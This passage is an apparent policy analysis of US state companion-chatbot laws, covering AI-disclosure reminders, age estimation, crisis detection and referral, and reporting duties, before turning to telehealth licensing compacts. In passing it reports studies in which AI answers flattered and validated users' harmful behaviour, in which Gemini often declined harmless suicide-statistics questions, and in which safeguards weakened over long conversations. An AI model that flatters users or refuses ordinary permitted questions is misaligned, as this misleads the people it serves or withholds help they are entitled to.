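Colorado exempts services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", a phrase that the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) asked the state to clarify. The Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would apply the phrase to bounded tasks such as answering a billing question. Menu-based and rule-based chatbots would qualify only if they can't produce sexually explicit content or hold a conversation about suicide or self-harm. It's unclear how this would apply to a billing chatbot that answers "I want to die" with a crisis line's number. One fixed reply is hardly a conversation, but an operator worried about losing the exemption might remove the reply, which would make the chatbot less safe.

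### When a chatbot must disclose that it is AI

All twelve laws require a clear disclosure that the user is talking to AI, but they differ on when and how often it must appear. Most of the intervals below come from MultiState's mid-2026 summary. The New York and California entries also reflect the laws those states enacted in the fall.

| State | First notice | Reminders to adults | Reminders to minors | Chatbot claims to be human |
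|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Banned with minors from January 1, 2027 |
| California | If a reasonable person would think the chatbot is human; always for known minors through 2026 | None | Every 3 hours for known minors through 2026; "periodically" from July 1, 2027 | Reasonable measures to prevent this with minors from July 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | First conversation of each day, and on request (proposed rules) | Every 3 hours | Notice that stays on the screen (proposed rules) | – |
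| Connecticut | Clear disclosure | Every 3 hours | Every hour | – |
| Washington | Clear disclosure | Every 3 hours | Every hour | Operators must prevent this with all users |
| Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Clear disclosure | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | – |
| Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Clear disclosure | – | Every 3 hours | – |
| Hawaii | Clear disclosure | – | – | – |

A dash means that neither MultiState nor Tobey and colleagues give a rule for that state, although the statute may contain one. The last column is the least complete. Tobey and colleagues report that in several states the ban on chatbots claiming to be human applies only when the user is a minor, but they don't name those states.

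Colorado's proposed rules are unusually specific about format. The notice for minors would have to stay visible without scrolling or clicking, in type at least as large as any other text on the screen. A product without a screen would have to play its notice louder than the rest of the conversation.

An operator also has to decide when one conversation ends and another begins. If opening a new chat restarted the three-hour clock, a person could talk to a companion all day without seeing a reminder. Colorado's proposal would prevent this by treating exchanges as one conversation when they continue across several chats or characters, even with temporary pauses. It doesn't set a maximum length for a pause, so an operator would have to choose one and be ready to justify it.

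### Three people, four hours

In a hypothetical case, three people each talk to the same companion chatbot for four hours without a break. Two are adults, one in New York and one in California. The third is a 15-year-old in Washington whose age the operator knows, and that session takes place after the state's law takes effect in 2027.

| Time | Adult in New York | Adult in California | Minor in Washington |
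|---|---|---|---|
| Start | AI notice | AI notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot is human | AI notice |
| 1 hour | – | – | Reminder |
| 2 hours | – | – | Reminder |
| 3 hours | Reminder | – | Reminder |
| 4 hours | – | – | Reminder if the session continues |

The New Yorker's next reminder would come after six hours. The Californian may see no AI notice if the chatbot is obviously software, although the operator must still disclose somewhere that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The Washington teenager gets at least four notices. Of the three states' companion laws, only Washington's expressly requires operators to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human when asked, whatever the user's age. An operator that allowed this claim elsewhere would still risk breaking consumer protection law.

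### Do the reminders help?

Legislators hope that these notices will make chatbots more transparent, prevent deception and curb excessive use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 analysis. The analysis cites no experiment showing that notices have these effects. A notice can correct a user's false belief that a person is replying, but someone who knows that a companion is software can still use it excessively.

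Reminders could also do harm. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody else will listen might feel lonelier with each reminder that no one is there. A reminder could interrupt a conversation about suicide when the person is most at risk. These risks are plausible but unproven, and the laws include no evidence that reminders every three hours work better than reminders every hour or every six.

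Operators could test the effects of disclosure notices by randomly varying their wording and timing, within the legal limits, and comparing how long people stay, what they understand and how distressed they feel afterward. Colorado's proposal gives them some reason to do so. When judging whether spoken notices come often enough, the state would consider whether the operator had tested users' understanding and whether the disclosure "supports safer decision-making".

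### How an operator comes to know that a user is a minor

Tobey and colleagues find extra duties toward minors in every companion law except New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's. Operators generally have to block sexually explicit content, avoid rewards designed to keep minors talking, prevent emotional manipulation and give parents some control. These duties apply only once the operator knows, suspects or works out that the user is under 18.

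Suppose a 15-year-old signs up with a false birth date that gives her age as 22. Over the next month, she mentions her sophomore English class, her learner's permit and her curfew.

SB 243's protections for minors apply only if the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. If the user enters a false birth date, the operator can point to it and has little incentive to look further. The law firm ZwillGen notes that another California law, AB 1043, may change this for apps. It requires app stores and operating systems to collect users' ages and send apps a signal with one of four age ranges. An operator that receives a signal that a user is a minor can hardly claim not to know, but the signal will be wrong if the user also gave the phone's operating system or app store a false age.

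Most of the companion laws also apply when the operator has *reason* to know that a user is a minor. Under those laws, the messages mentioning the English class and the curfew count against the operator, at least if its systems process those messages for other purposes.

Colorado and Georgia require operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, so an operator can't just wait for signs of a user's age. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

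### Colorado's proposed rules

The Colorado attorney general proposed detailed rules for the state's companion chatbot law on August 11, 2026. The law doesn't require rules, but the attorney general believes they would make operators' duties clearer, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A revised draft followed on October 6, and the rules were not final at the public hearing on October 26, so the August details described here may change. The operator duties in the law itself apply from January 1, 2027.

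Under the August draft, an operator could not rely only on a birth date that the user types in, or make a government ID the only way to prove age. It would have to use signals from app stores and devices where the law provides for them, and reconsider its estimate of the user's age as new evidence arrived. It could not treat someone as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive result.

The draft lists recurring talk of high school among the signs that an operator should not ignore, so the 15-year-old's messages would count. But to notice them, the operator has to analyze private conversations, including ones about depression or abuse, for clues about age. The draft limits this by barring operators from using age data for other purposes. It would also turn off memory and training on conversations by default for minors' accounts.

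In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw replied that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement. That's a fair complaint about the rules, though it's weaker for duties the statute already spells out, such as disclosing that the chatbot is AI.

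### Connecticut's "capable of" standard

Most states require operators to take reasonable measures against harmful conversations with minors. Connecticut instead forbids offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's list of these interactions is longer than those in other states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

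This standard is hard to meet because chatbots generate their replies partly by chance. Suppose an operator's safeguards let through one prohibited reply per million replies, and minors in Connecticut receive two million replies a month. About two prohibited replies will reach them each month. In a state that requires reasonable measures, the operator could defend itself by pointing to its tests, filters and quick repairs. In Connecticut, the same test results might prove that the operator could foresee the problem, which gives a cautious company a reason to test less.

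The operator could argue that "reasonably foreseeable" excludes replies that appear only after elaborate attempts to defeat the safeguards. It could also argue that the law concerns the whole product, so a model that can produce a harmful reply is acceptable if a separate filter reliably blocks it. If courts reject both arguments, the surest way to comply may be to exclude minors. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a children's bill with a similar test, over this concern in 2025. The bill would have required chatbots open to minors to be "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behavior.

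### California's SB 1119

Under the final text of California's SB 1119, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine each user's age, mainly through the AB 1043 signal, or give every user the protections meant for children. The second option avoids age checks but burdens adults, because the law's time limits would apply to them until the operator actually knew they weren't children.

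An operator that admits minors must turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default. It must also limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The Washington teenager's four-hour session would therefore be impossible in California without a parent's permission.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from doing any of 14 things with a minor. These include expressing romantic interest, discouraging the user from taking breaks, claiming to be sentient, and trying to diagnose or treat the user's mental health. The restriction on diagnosis and treatment does not apply if the chatbot is an FDA-regulated medical device and also falls under federal health privacy law. This gives California something close to a therapy law for minors, even though the governor vetoed the broader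 SB 903.

Two other prohibitions cover "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. The Assembly committee's analysis cites some evidence for the rule on flattery, from a Stanford study in which AI answers validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people's answers did. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, participants were less willing to repair conflicts with other people.

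The evidence on emotional support is more mixed. The Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 analysis mentions another Stanford study, in which 3 percent of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting their suicidal thoughts. The study relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group, but the finding is a reason to read the prohibition narrowly, as barring a chatbot from encouraging teenagers to depend on it but not from comforting a frightened teenager.

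The law also bars operators from selling personal information from a minor's chats or using it to target advertisements at that minor. Operators must assess and reduce the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot.

California law seems to require no timed reminders for minors between January 1 and July 1, 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder and the measures against sexually explicit content. It sets no date for the deletion, so the default date of January 1 applies, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July 1. An operator that already sends reminders has little reason to stop, especially since it would have to start again in July.

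### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's October 2026 law covers far more products than its 2025 law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to any generative AI that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes almost every general-purpose assistant. The older law remains in force, so an assistant that doesn't qualify as an "AI companion" could be required to provide all the new protections for minors but no reminders for adults.

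The law defines a protected minor as someone the operator *actually knows* is under 18, but the operator must also keep the prohibited features off for every user until it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. A user's own statement is enough to show that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Until the state's detailed rules on age checks take effect, the operator must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't depend on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information right after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

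Several of the twelve prohibited features would affect ordinary conversations about mental health. The chatbot may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the minor, which rules out a therapist character. It also may not present anything as its personal opinion. "I think you should tell your mom" might break this rule, while "telling a parent can help" probably would not. The chatbot may not ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The law also bans all flattery, while California's rule covers only excessive flattery.

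The restriction on memory may cause the most trouble. With minors, a chatbot can't use information about their health or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. This prevents a companion chatbot from using a teenager's past disclosures to build intimacy. But if a 16-year-old writes on Monday that he has been cutting himself, and on Tuesday that "today was worse", the law, read literally, forbids the chatbot to connect the two messages. It contains no exception for safety, whereas California's limit on memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

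## Crisis protocols: detection, referral and escalation

A crisis protocol is the procedure a chatbot follows to detect suicidal or self-harm expressions and refer the user to help. It has to catch messages as indirect as "today was worse." All twelve companion laws require a protocol, and Tobey and colleagues note that most states make it a condition of offering the chatbot there. Typically, a detector scores each message, and the chatbot replies with a referral if the score is high enough. If the danger continues, the operator takes a further step. The operator also logs each event, partly because several states ask for an annual count.

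### What each state requires

New York's law is one of the least specific. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires the protocol to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and to refer the user to a crisis service such as 988, the national suicide and crisis hotline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires operators to publish details of their protocols and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. Some laws taking effect in 2027 specify what must happen if a user remains in danger after the first referral.

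| State | What the protocol must detect | Standard for detection | If the risk continues | Publication and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | "Reasonable efforts" | None | None |
| California | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Evidence-based measurement | None | Published protocol; annual report to the state from July 1, 2027 |
| Hawaii | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Evidence-based measurement | None | Annual report to the state from January 1, 2028 |
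| Oregon | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Evidence-based methods | Further intervention based on clinical best practices | Published protocol and annual referral count |
| Connecticut | Risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence | Evidence-based methods | Second referral, consistent with clinical best practices | Published protocol |
| Colorado | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Evidence-based methods | Escalation for repeated or severe signs | Annual report to the attorney general |
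| Georgia | Suicide, self-harm, eating-disorder self-harm, threats of violence | "Reasonable methods" | Escalation for repeated or severe signs | Published summary and annual referral count |
| Washington | Suicidal ideation, self-harm, eating disorders | "Reasonable methods" | None | Published protocol and annual referral count |
| Rhode Island | Suicidal ideation, self-harm, harm to others | – | – | – |
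| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | – | – | – |

"None" means the statute's crisis provisions contain no such duty. A dash means the summaries by Tobey and colleagues and by MultiState don't mention one, so an operator should check the statute itself.

Laws that list more harms require more than a suicide detector. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) counts eating disorders as a form of self-harm. A user who writes that she hasn't eaten since Sunday and feels proud of it may never mention death or injury, so a classifier trained only on suicidal messages would probably give her a low risk score. Washington also requires reasonable measures against content that describes how to self-harm, even if it doesn't encourage self-harm.

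MultiState lists Connecticut and Rhode Island as the states that extend crisis protocols to violence toward others. Georgia should be on that list too, because Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) defines "severe harm" to include serious injury from threats of violence. Operators must respond with the same kind of referral that a suicidal user gets. Neither Georgia's law nor the crisis provisions in Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) require the operator to warn a possible victim or call the police. Connecticut limits its duty to expressions "clearly indicating" a risk, which gives an operator some defense when its detector misses a vague remark.

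The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a user to seriously injure someone, but it doesn't require them to detect threats against others. Operators must also keep the chatbot from seeming human while a user is seeking crisis help.

### What "evidence-based" detection could mean

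Most of the statutes that require evidence-based methods don't define them. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicide outside clinical settings (*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*). An operator therefore has to decide what evidence is good enough without knowing whether the regulator will agree.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules are the most detailed on detection. They would require a method that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, sensitivity and specificity. Their examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. That question asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm.

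These scales are questionnaires that a person answers, usually in a clinic. A chatbot's detector has to work from whatever the user types, which might be a joke, song lyrics or half a sentence, so evidence that a questionnaire works doesn't show that the detector works. An operator could test the detector by having clinicians rate a sample of conversations using one of the scales, then measuring how often its results match their ratings. Alternatively, the chatbot could ask the scale's questions itself after a worrying message. This is closer to what researchers have validated, but it turns a conversation into a clinical screening, which few users of a general-purpose assistant expect.

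California's duty to measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based" methods appears in the section on annual reports, but those reports count referrals, not cases of suicidal ideation. An earlier version of the bill would have required a count of each time the operator detected suicidal ideation, according to a California Legislature analysis. The duty to measure ideation may be left over from that earlier requirement, but operators still have to comply with it.

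### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people not in danger whom it does not flag. Even when both are high, most alerts can be wrong if the base rate, the share of users who are in danger, is low.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a chatbot with 1,000,000 weekly users has the same rate, and its detector has 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity.

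| | Planning or intent | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 1,425 of the 1,500 people in danger and misses 75. It also flags 1 percent of everyone else, which is 9,985 people, so only about one alert in eight is correct.

Better sensitivity would barely change that proportion. If the detector caught all 1,500 people, about 13 percent of its alerts would be correct, up from 12.5 percent. Raising specificity to 99.9 percent would cut the false alerts to about 1,000 and make 59 percent of alerts correct. But an operator that raises specificity by requiring a higher score for an alert will usually miss more people in danger.

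These figures treat each user's week as one test, but a real detector may score every message. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alert. So an operator needs to know whether "99 percent specificity" refers to messages, conversations or people.

The 0.15 percent figure is uncertain. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can change the numbers considerably. People who confide in a companion chatbot may also be in danger more often than people who mostly ask an assistant for help with email.

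Some of the 9,985 false alerts are still useful. Some of the people flagged may have suicidal thoughts but no plan, and most of the laws require a referral for thoughts alone. Others may be grieving or desperate in some other way and might welcome a referral. The one-in-eight figure measures how well the detector identifies planning or intent, which is narrower than what the statutes cover.

### How chatbots reply to suicidal users

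Chatbots handle the most explicit questions about suicide better than the ambiguous ones. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question 100 times to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions rated very high risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones, such as requests for statistics, while Gemini often declined to answer even harmless questions. The chatbots were inconsistent at the risk levels in between.

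Single questions are an easy test in one respect, because the danger is usually visible in the wording. In the bridge test by Moore and colleagues, the danger sign was a lost job combined with a question about tall bridges. Hanson describes a similar failure in recent pilot studies. A user mentioned wondering about death lately, without thinking about how or when, and the model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Clinicians call such thoughts passive suicidal ideation, and a detector that looks for plans and methods will tend to miss them.

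Products sold for mental health haven't reliably done better. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025), Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 chatbots with messages of rising severity based on the Columbia scale. None met the researchers' original standard for an adequate reply. Fifteen met a relaxed standard, and the other 14 were inadequate, often because they couldn't supply emergency contact information.

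A detector can also react to the wrong feature of a message. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's health product with cases written by clinicians. Its crisis messages appeared more often when a suicidal patient described no specific method than when the patient named one. A clinician would want the reverse, and a test using only general statements like "I want to die" would not have revealed the problem.

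OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later. Two months later, the company reported that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult self-harm and suicide conversations, compared with 77 percent for the previous version, and was more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations.

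Those are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the conversations and wrote the standard. The clinicians who helped it grade replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Their disagreement limits the precision of any such score, including those in the independent studies.

Laboratory tests don't show how often real users get a referral. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supported the state's chatbot law, cites a national survey in JAMA Network Open of young people who had asked AI for mental health advice. More than 40 percent said AI had never directed them to professional help or crisis resources. Some of them may have asked about problems such as exam nerves, which wouldn't normally call for a hotline, so the figure doesn't measure how often crisis protocols fail.

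The statutes leave the rest of the reply largely to the operator. California's annual report must include protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, this would favor a chatbot that recites a crisis line number and changes the subject. Hawaii's legislature used much of the same language but referred to responses "promoting" suicidal ideation. That wording lets the chatbot keep talking supportively with the user, and California's legislature probably meant the same thing.

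### Matching the referral to the place

A chatbot can refer users anywhere in the United States to the 988 line without identifying their state. Callers can first choose the veterans' line or Spanish-language counselors. The phone network routes other calls to a local crisis center, and national backup centers take calls that the local one can't answer.

For its first two years, the 988 crisis line routed callers to local centers by area code. A student living in Seattle with a Chicago number would reach a center in Illinois, where counselors would know little about services in Seattle. In October 2024, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules requiring wireless carriers to route 988 calls by the caller's approximate location. The network uses the area around the cell tower, so the center doesn't receive the caller's exact position.

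Referral is one of the easier duties to standardize. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires contact information for 988 and a hyperlink, and a chatbot that gives both everywhere will also meet most other states' referral requirements. Oregon lets the chatbot instead offer an accredited youth peer-support line to users the operator identifies as under 25. This is optional, so an operator that doesn't know a user's age can keep to 988.

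A user's country matters far more than their state when a chatbot refers them to a crisis line. Someone in London who dials 988 won't reach the American line, and someone in Toronto will reach Canada's own suicide line, which uses the same number. Robert Hart, a reporter in London, tested chatbots' referrals for The Verge in *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (2025). ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave suitable British services, but several other chatbots offered American numbers or asked Hart to look for help himself.

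An IP address can also lead a chatbot to give a crisis line for the wrong country, for instance when a traveler's connection runs through a server at home. The chatbot can reduce this risk by saying which country the number serves and asking where the user is. It should give the number before asking, because a person in crisis may not answer.

Even after a correct referral, the user still has to call. Oregon's law requires AI companion apps to provide the phone number and the link, although Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) describes it as immediately connecting users in crisis to resources such as 988.

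### Over-referral and missed cases

A low threshold for referring users to crisis services makes sense because a missed case can end in a death, while an unnecessary referral usually takes only a few seconds of the user's time. It is also legally safer, since a regulator is more likely to investigate a suicide than an unnecessary referral.

Unnecessary referrals can still do harm. A woman who writes about her brother's suicide ten years ago may want to talk about him, and if a hotline number follows every message, she may feel that the subject is unwelcome. Someone with long-standing suicidal thoughts may learn which words trigger a referral and stop using them, which makes the next crisis harder to detect. Crisis centers could also receive more calls from people who don't need crisis support, though many people will never dial the number. Researchers have measured these effects much less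 than they have measured chatbots' replies.

Detecting crises also reduces users' privacy, especially when the detector is designed to infer more about them. Hanson points out that Oregon's duty to detect "intent" requires operators to infer a user's state of mind. Washington and Connecticut both restrict how companies process inferred health data, so operators have to reconcile safety laws with privacy laws, sometimes within the same state. Training a better detector requires more of users' sensitive conversations, and removing identifying details can also remove context the detector needs to learn from.

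An operator can set different thresholds for different responses, showing a short, gentle referral at a low score and reserving more intrusive steps for stronger evidence. The presentation can vary too, since a sentence within a sympathetic reply is easier to accept than a screen that blocks the conversation.

### When the danger continues

Suppose a man in Portland, Oregon, writes that he wants to die. The chatbot gives him the 988 number and link. Ten minutes later he writes, "I called them once. It didn't help."

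An earlier version of Oregon's *SB 1546* would have required the chatbot to repeat the referral until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts, even if the user had just explained why that might not work. The enacted law instead requires the operator to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide on an additional intervention.

The statute doesn't define that intervention. An operator might reasonably have the chatbot ask whether the user is safe at the moment, suggest moving anything dangerous out of reach, and help him choose a friend to call. It could also offer a text line in case he would rather not talk. Because it is hard to claim "expertise" without consulting experts, the operator should involve clinicians in writing this sequence and keep a record of their reasons.

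Tobey and colleagues list Colorado, Georgia and Oregon as the states that require escalation. Connecticut belongs on the list too, because its text requires a referral to mental health services, in line with clinical best practices, after a second detected expression. Its duty is narrower than Oregon's, because another referral can satisfy it. Georgia requires "escalation procedures" but doesn't describe them. Hanson adds that none of the laws sets a threshold at which the chatbot must end the conversation, and ending it could leave the man in Portland with nobody to talk to.

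Colorado's draft rules define the trigger more precisely. The signs must either recur throughout a user's interactions or show a heightened risk on an evidence-based measure. To detect recurring signs, the operator has to keep a record of them, which is hard to reconcile with the limits on memory for minors in the same draft and in New York's October 2026 law. Colorado might accept a separate safety record that the chatbot can't use in ordinary conversation, but it's unclear whether New York would.

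Washington and Georgia allow either automated or human responses, so operators there don't have to employ reviewers. If they do, the base rate determines the workload. Reviewing the 11,410 weekly alerts in the earlier example at five minutes each would take about 950 hours, or 24 people working full time, and most of that time would go to false alerts.

A second screening step helps remove false alerts. Suppose the chatbot asks follow-up questions after each alert, and these have 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, with errors independent of the first detector's. About 1,280 people in danger and 1,000 others would still be flagged, so more than half of the remaining alerts would be correct. The second step would also drop about 140 people who are in danger, though they would already have received the first referral.

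Calling the police requires the strongest evidence. If an operator called them after every first alert in the example, seven of every eight visits would go to someone who wasn't planning suicide, and an unexpected police visit can itself be dangerous or humiliating. The operator also may not know the person's address. Alerting a parent, as California's SB 1119 requires, raises a similar but smaller problem. It can bring help quickly but can also expose a teenager whose distress is about that parent.

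### What the operator has to count

California, Hawaii, Oregon, Georgia and Washington all require operators to disclose each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including information that identifies users. Operators report the number to a state health office in California and Hawaii, and must publish it in the other three states. Georgia and Washington require it to appear in the app as well as on the website.

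The number of referrals is easy to misread. In the earlier example, an operator that made one referral per flagged user would report 11,410 for the week. That figure includes the 9,985 false alerts and omits the 75 people the system missed. If referrals double the next year, more users may be in danger, or the operator may have lowered its threshold or gained customers. Because the laws require operators to count notifications, one person who sees the message ten times adds ten to the total.

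California asks for the number of times "the operator" issued a referral and does not expressly limit this to users in California, so it is also unclear whether referrals to users elsewhere count. An operator that logs which state the user appears to be in with each referral can produce either figure and explain which one it reported.

The version of SB 243 that would have required a count of detected cases would also have required data on how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, as well as regular independent audits. The final law omits those provisions, which would have revealed more about the product. Colorado may require some of this information. According to the Colorado Attorney General, the state's statute lets the attorney general require additional measures of the "efficacy and reliability" of safeguards. To be useful, these measures would have to include an estimate of missed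 cases, which an operator can get only by having people review a sample of the conversations its detector did not flag.

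## What telehealth licensing shows about a patchwork of state rules

Doctors and therapists who treat patients by phone or video had to work under differing state rules long before chatbots existed. States have tried special licenses, interstate agreements and temporary waivers to make this easier. Some of that experience applies to chatbots, but the interstate agreements depend on a professional license, which software doesn't have.

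### How states came to license medicine at a distance

In *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*, Judge Hardiman (2026) traces medical licensing to at least 1518, when Henry VIII let the Royal College of Physicians decide who could practice in London. Nearly every American state required a license by the 1830s. Most then repealed their laws, partly because medicine was poor and often harmful. As medicine improved, states passed licensing laws again, and by 1898 every state had one.

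The Supreme Court confirmed this power in 1889 in *Dent v. West Virginia*. West Virginia required doctors to have graduated from a reputable medical college, practiced in the state for ten years, or passed a state examination. Frank Dent had practiced for less than ten years, and the state board of health didn't accept his college as reputable. The Court upheld his conviction, reasoning that a state may protect people from incompetent doctors as long as its requirements relate to the profession and a person can meet them through reasonable study.

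Dent saw his patients in person, so it was clear which state's law applied. With telemedicine, the doctor and the patient can be in different states. The usual rule is that care takes place where the patient is, so a doctor in Boston who treats a patient in Newark by video is practicing medicine in New Jersey. This rule lets patients complain to their own state's medical board and prevents doctors from choosing the most lenient state and treating the whole country from there.

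In 1996, the Federation of State Medical Boards proposed a special license for doctors who treat patients in another state only remotely. Some states created such licenses, with lighter requirements than a full license, but a doctor with patients in ten states still needed permission from each state.

### Four compacts

A licensure compact is an agreement among states that makes it easier for a professional licensed in one to practice in the others. Four compacts matter most for mental health care, and they work in different ways.

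The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact speeds up the ordinary process of getting licensed in other states for psychiatrists and other physicians. A doctor's home state checks their qualifications and background, then issues a letter that the doctor can use to apply elsewhere. Each state that accepts the application issues a separate, full license. The first went to a Wisconsin doctor in April 2017 for practice in Colorado, according to AMA's *What's the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact?*. States issued 3,633 licenses in March 2026. The compact's commission counts more than 220,000 licenses and 65,000 physicians, or a little over three licenses per doctor (IMLCC, 2026).

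Under PSYPACT, an interstate compact for psychologists, a single authorization lets a psychologist treat clients in every member state without a second license. *PSYPACT States* gives the example of an Illinois psychologist who, with this authorization, can treat a client in Tennessee by video.

The Counseling Compact combines features of both. A counselor applies for a "privilege to practice" in each state they choose, which has the same effect as a license but takes only minutes to get. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *6 states grant cross-state counseling privileges* compares this to states recognizing one another's driver's licenses, but drivers don't have to apply and pay a fee before they cross a border. Ohio charges $55 for a privilege, according to the Counseling Compact. The privilege doesn't renew automatically with the home license, so a counselor who renews only the home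 license could end up practicing without permission in other states.

Social workers are supposed to get a multistate license valid in all member states, but nobody has received one yet. Agents of Change (2025), an exam preparation company that updated its guide in November 2026, expects the necessary data system in spring 2027.

| Compact | What a professional gets | Members | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
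| Medical | A separate license from each chosen state | 44 states, Washington, D.C., and Guam | 41 states issuing licenses (October 2026) |
| Psychology | One authorization for all member states | 43 states and jurisdictions (fall 2025) | Operating since July 2020 |
| Counseling | A privilege for each chosen state | 40 states and Washington, D.C. | 11 states live (October 2026) |
| Social work | One license for all member states | 35 states (November 2026) | No licenses issued |

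The medical figures come from CompHealth (2026), a staffing company, and the psychology count from PSYPACT (2025).

Passing a compact is much quicker than putting it into operation. The social work compact formally began in April 2024, when the seventh state passed it, according to ASWB's *Social Work Licensure Compact* (2026). More than two and a half years later, social workers still can't use it to treat clients in other states. In the Counseling Compact, each state must adopt rules, arrange federal background checks and supply its license data in a common format before its counselors can take part.

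The compacts make it easier to start practicing in a state, but they leave each state's rules on care in place. A doctor who gets a Colorado license through the medical compact has to follow Colorado's medical practice law when treating patients there. Counselors even have to check each state's law on advertising.

### What the pandemic waivers changed

In 2020, states relaxed their licensing rules so that patients could get care without traveling. New Jersey let out-of-state doctors treat existing patients remotely without a New Jersey license, and let them treat anyone remotely for COVID-19. It also offered qualified applicants a free temporary license within 24 hours.

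In *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits Among Medicare Beneficiaries During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) studied who used this freedom. Of the Medicare patients who had a telemedicine visit in the first half of 2021, about 5 percent had at least one with an out-of-state clinician. People in counties near a state border accounted for 57 percent of the out-of-state visits. In about 63 percent of all out-of-state visits, the patient had already seen the same clinician in person.

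So many of these patients had a doctor across a nearby state line, and most weren't searching the country for a new one. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, though, and younger people looking for a therapist may behave differently.

Many states later ended their waivers. By January 2024, New Jersey was one of 30 states that limited telehealth across state lines, according to Healio's *‘Across state lines’* (2024). Shannon MacDonald, a Boston cancer specialist, told Healio that patients had liked video follow-ups because a spouse could be there if the news was bad. Some who flew to Boston came alone because they couldn't afford childcare and a second plane ticket.

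The location rule can produce odd results for such patients. Someone who lives near a state border could drive into a state where the doctor is licensed and legally take the video call from a parked car, although the doctor's qualifications and advice would be the same if the patient stayed at home.

### The challenge to New Jersey's rule

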